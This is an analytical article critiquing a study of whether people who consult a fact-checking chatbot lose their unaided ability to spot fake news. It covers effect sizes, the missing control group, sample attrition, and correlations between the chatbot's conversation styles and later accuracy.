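All of these figures are percentage points, although the paper's abstract and much of the press coverage give "21%" and "15%". If someone goes from 60% correct to 81.3%, their accuracy rises by 21.3 percentage points, which is a 36% increase.

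The 15-point decline is measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already talked to the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* also describes it as a decline from their performance before the study started, which is incorrect. The other comparison uses the judgements people made before their first conversation, and the decline there was less than half as large and could be due to chance.

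The decline in accuracy at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, or 26 points over the month. Accuracy on real items barely changed. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to trust the chatbot to verify stories may have become less vigilant when judging suspicious ones on their own.

### What a control group would have shown

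No group did the same tasks without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. Participants may have become bored by the third session, or the later items may happen to have been harder. A control group would have allowed a simple correction:

> effect of the chatbot = change in the group with it − change in the group without it

If people who had never talked to the chatbot also became 10 points less accurate by week four, the chatbot would account for only about 5 points of the 15-point decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that tiredness may have contributed to the drop within sessions, which lasted about 40 minutes.

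They take the smaller decline at the start of sessions as a sign that people partly recovered between sessions, but the data don't firmly establish this either. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points in either direction if we treat them as independent. Participants may have recovered between sessions, or their unaided skill may have declined by a similar amount throughout.

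The starting measure is the better test of lasting skill, because participants had spent two weeks away from the study's chatbot by the time they took it. The estimated change on this measure ranges from a 15-point decline to an improvement of less than 2 points. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, which is some evidence that participants were not learning from the chatbot.

The final sample was also small and selected. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, leaving 67.

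### People who felt they were improving

In the first and last sessions, Rani and colleagues asked participants whether the AI had taught them to identify true and false information. They classified 18 of the 67 participants (27%) as having moved from scepticism to confidence in the AI. One of the 18 complained in the first session that the chatbot cited no sources, but by week four said it had taught them to compare several credible sources.

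MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better even as their performance declined. But the 15-point decline is an average over all participants, so some of the 18 who felt they were getting better may really have improved. The paper's groups also overlap. It uses the same participant's answers to illustrate both "Growing Skeptics", who distanced themselves from the AI, and "Dependency Developers", who came to rely on it passively. That participant said the chatbot had checked several sources "for me, so I was fairly passive in this process", which could fit either group.

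Still, people could plausibly mistake the chatbot's ability for their own, because they finished each conversation with more correct answers than they had started with but never practised finding those answers themselves. Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100%. Comparing these ratings with their accuracy on the unaided items would measure this mistake better, by showing whether people became overconfident in themselves as their skill declined.

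### Why unaided skill matters for checking

The experiment measured how well people judge news on their own, not how well they judge the chatbot. It could hardly have measured the latter, because the researchers deliberately made the chatbot reliable by running 55 items through it beforehand and removing the six it got wrong.

In these conditions, trusting the chatbot was correct. Participants who had misjudged an item changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and those who had judged it correctly kept their answer in 99%. The measured rate at which participants agreed with the chatbot also rose over the weeks, from 20.9% to 28.5%. Rani and colleagues see this as a sign of possible overreliance, but a well-calibrated user would also have agreed more with a chatbot that had been right so far.

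Unaided skill matters because a user needs it to notice when a less reliable chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot labels ten fake stories as real, and a user looks closely at all ten. Someone who spots 70% of fakes without help will catch seven of these errors on average. If that skill falls by 26 points, they will catch between four and five, even if they check just as often and know exactly how often the chatbot is wrong. (This assumes that the stories that fool the chatbot are no harder for people than other fakes.)

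People can compensate by checking in ways that don't depend on their ability to spot fakes, such as looking up whether other news organisations report the same event. The experiment measured unaided judgements, so it did not test this kind of checking, which is probably more useful as AI-generated images become harder to recognise.

### Chatbots that ask and chatbots that tell

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversation styles associated with better detection of fakes later. A language model labelled each conversation for 21 styles, and the researchers correlated each style with accuracy on fake items. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

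| What happened in the conversation | Accuracy with the chatbot | Accuracy afterwards without it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asked guiding questions | −0.18 | 0.29* |
| It probed more deeply over several messages | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| It looked for flaws in the image | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| It played devil's advocate | −0.56* | −0.24 |
| It asked how confident the person was | −0.11 | −0.42* |

When the AI asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation but better afterwards. Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn to discern the truth. This is plausible, because answering a question about a suspicious photograph gives people practice that they don't get from reading a verdict.

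The correlations are weak evidence for it, though. With 21 styles and three measures of accuracy, the researchers could test up to 63 correlations, of which about three would be significant by chance alone. The result for guiding questions is only just significant (p = 0.047).

The chatbot may also have adapted its style to the person. People who received guiding questions were already better at spotting fakes at the start of sessions, with a correlation of 0.46, stronger than the one afterwards. Rani and colleagues suggest that such questions may have taught people this skill. But the chatbot may also ask more questions when someone gives thoughtful reasons for a judgement, and is more likely to give the answer straight away when someone writes "no idea". In that case the questions would have reflected existing skill rather than preserved it.

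To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions (the "coach"), one that gives answers, or no chatbot. If the coach protects skill, its users should lose less accuracy over the month than users of the other chatbot. Both chatbots should also make some mistakes, so that the researchers can see whether people with better unaided skill catch more of them.
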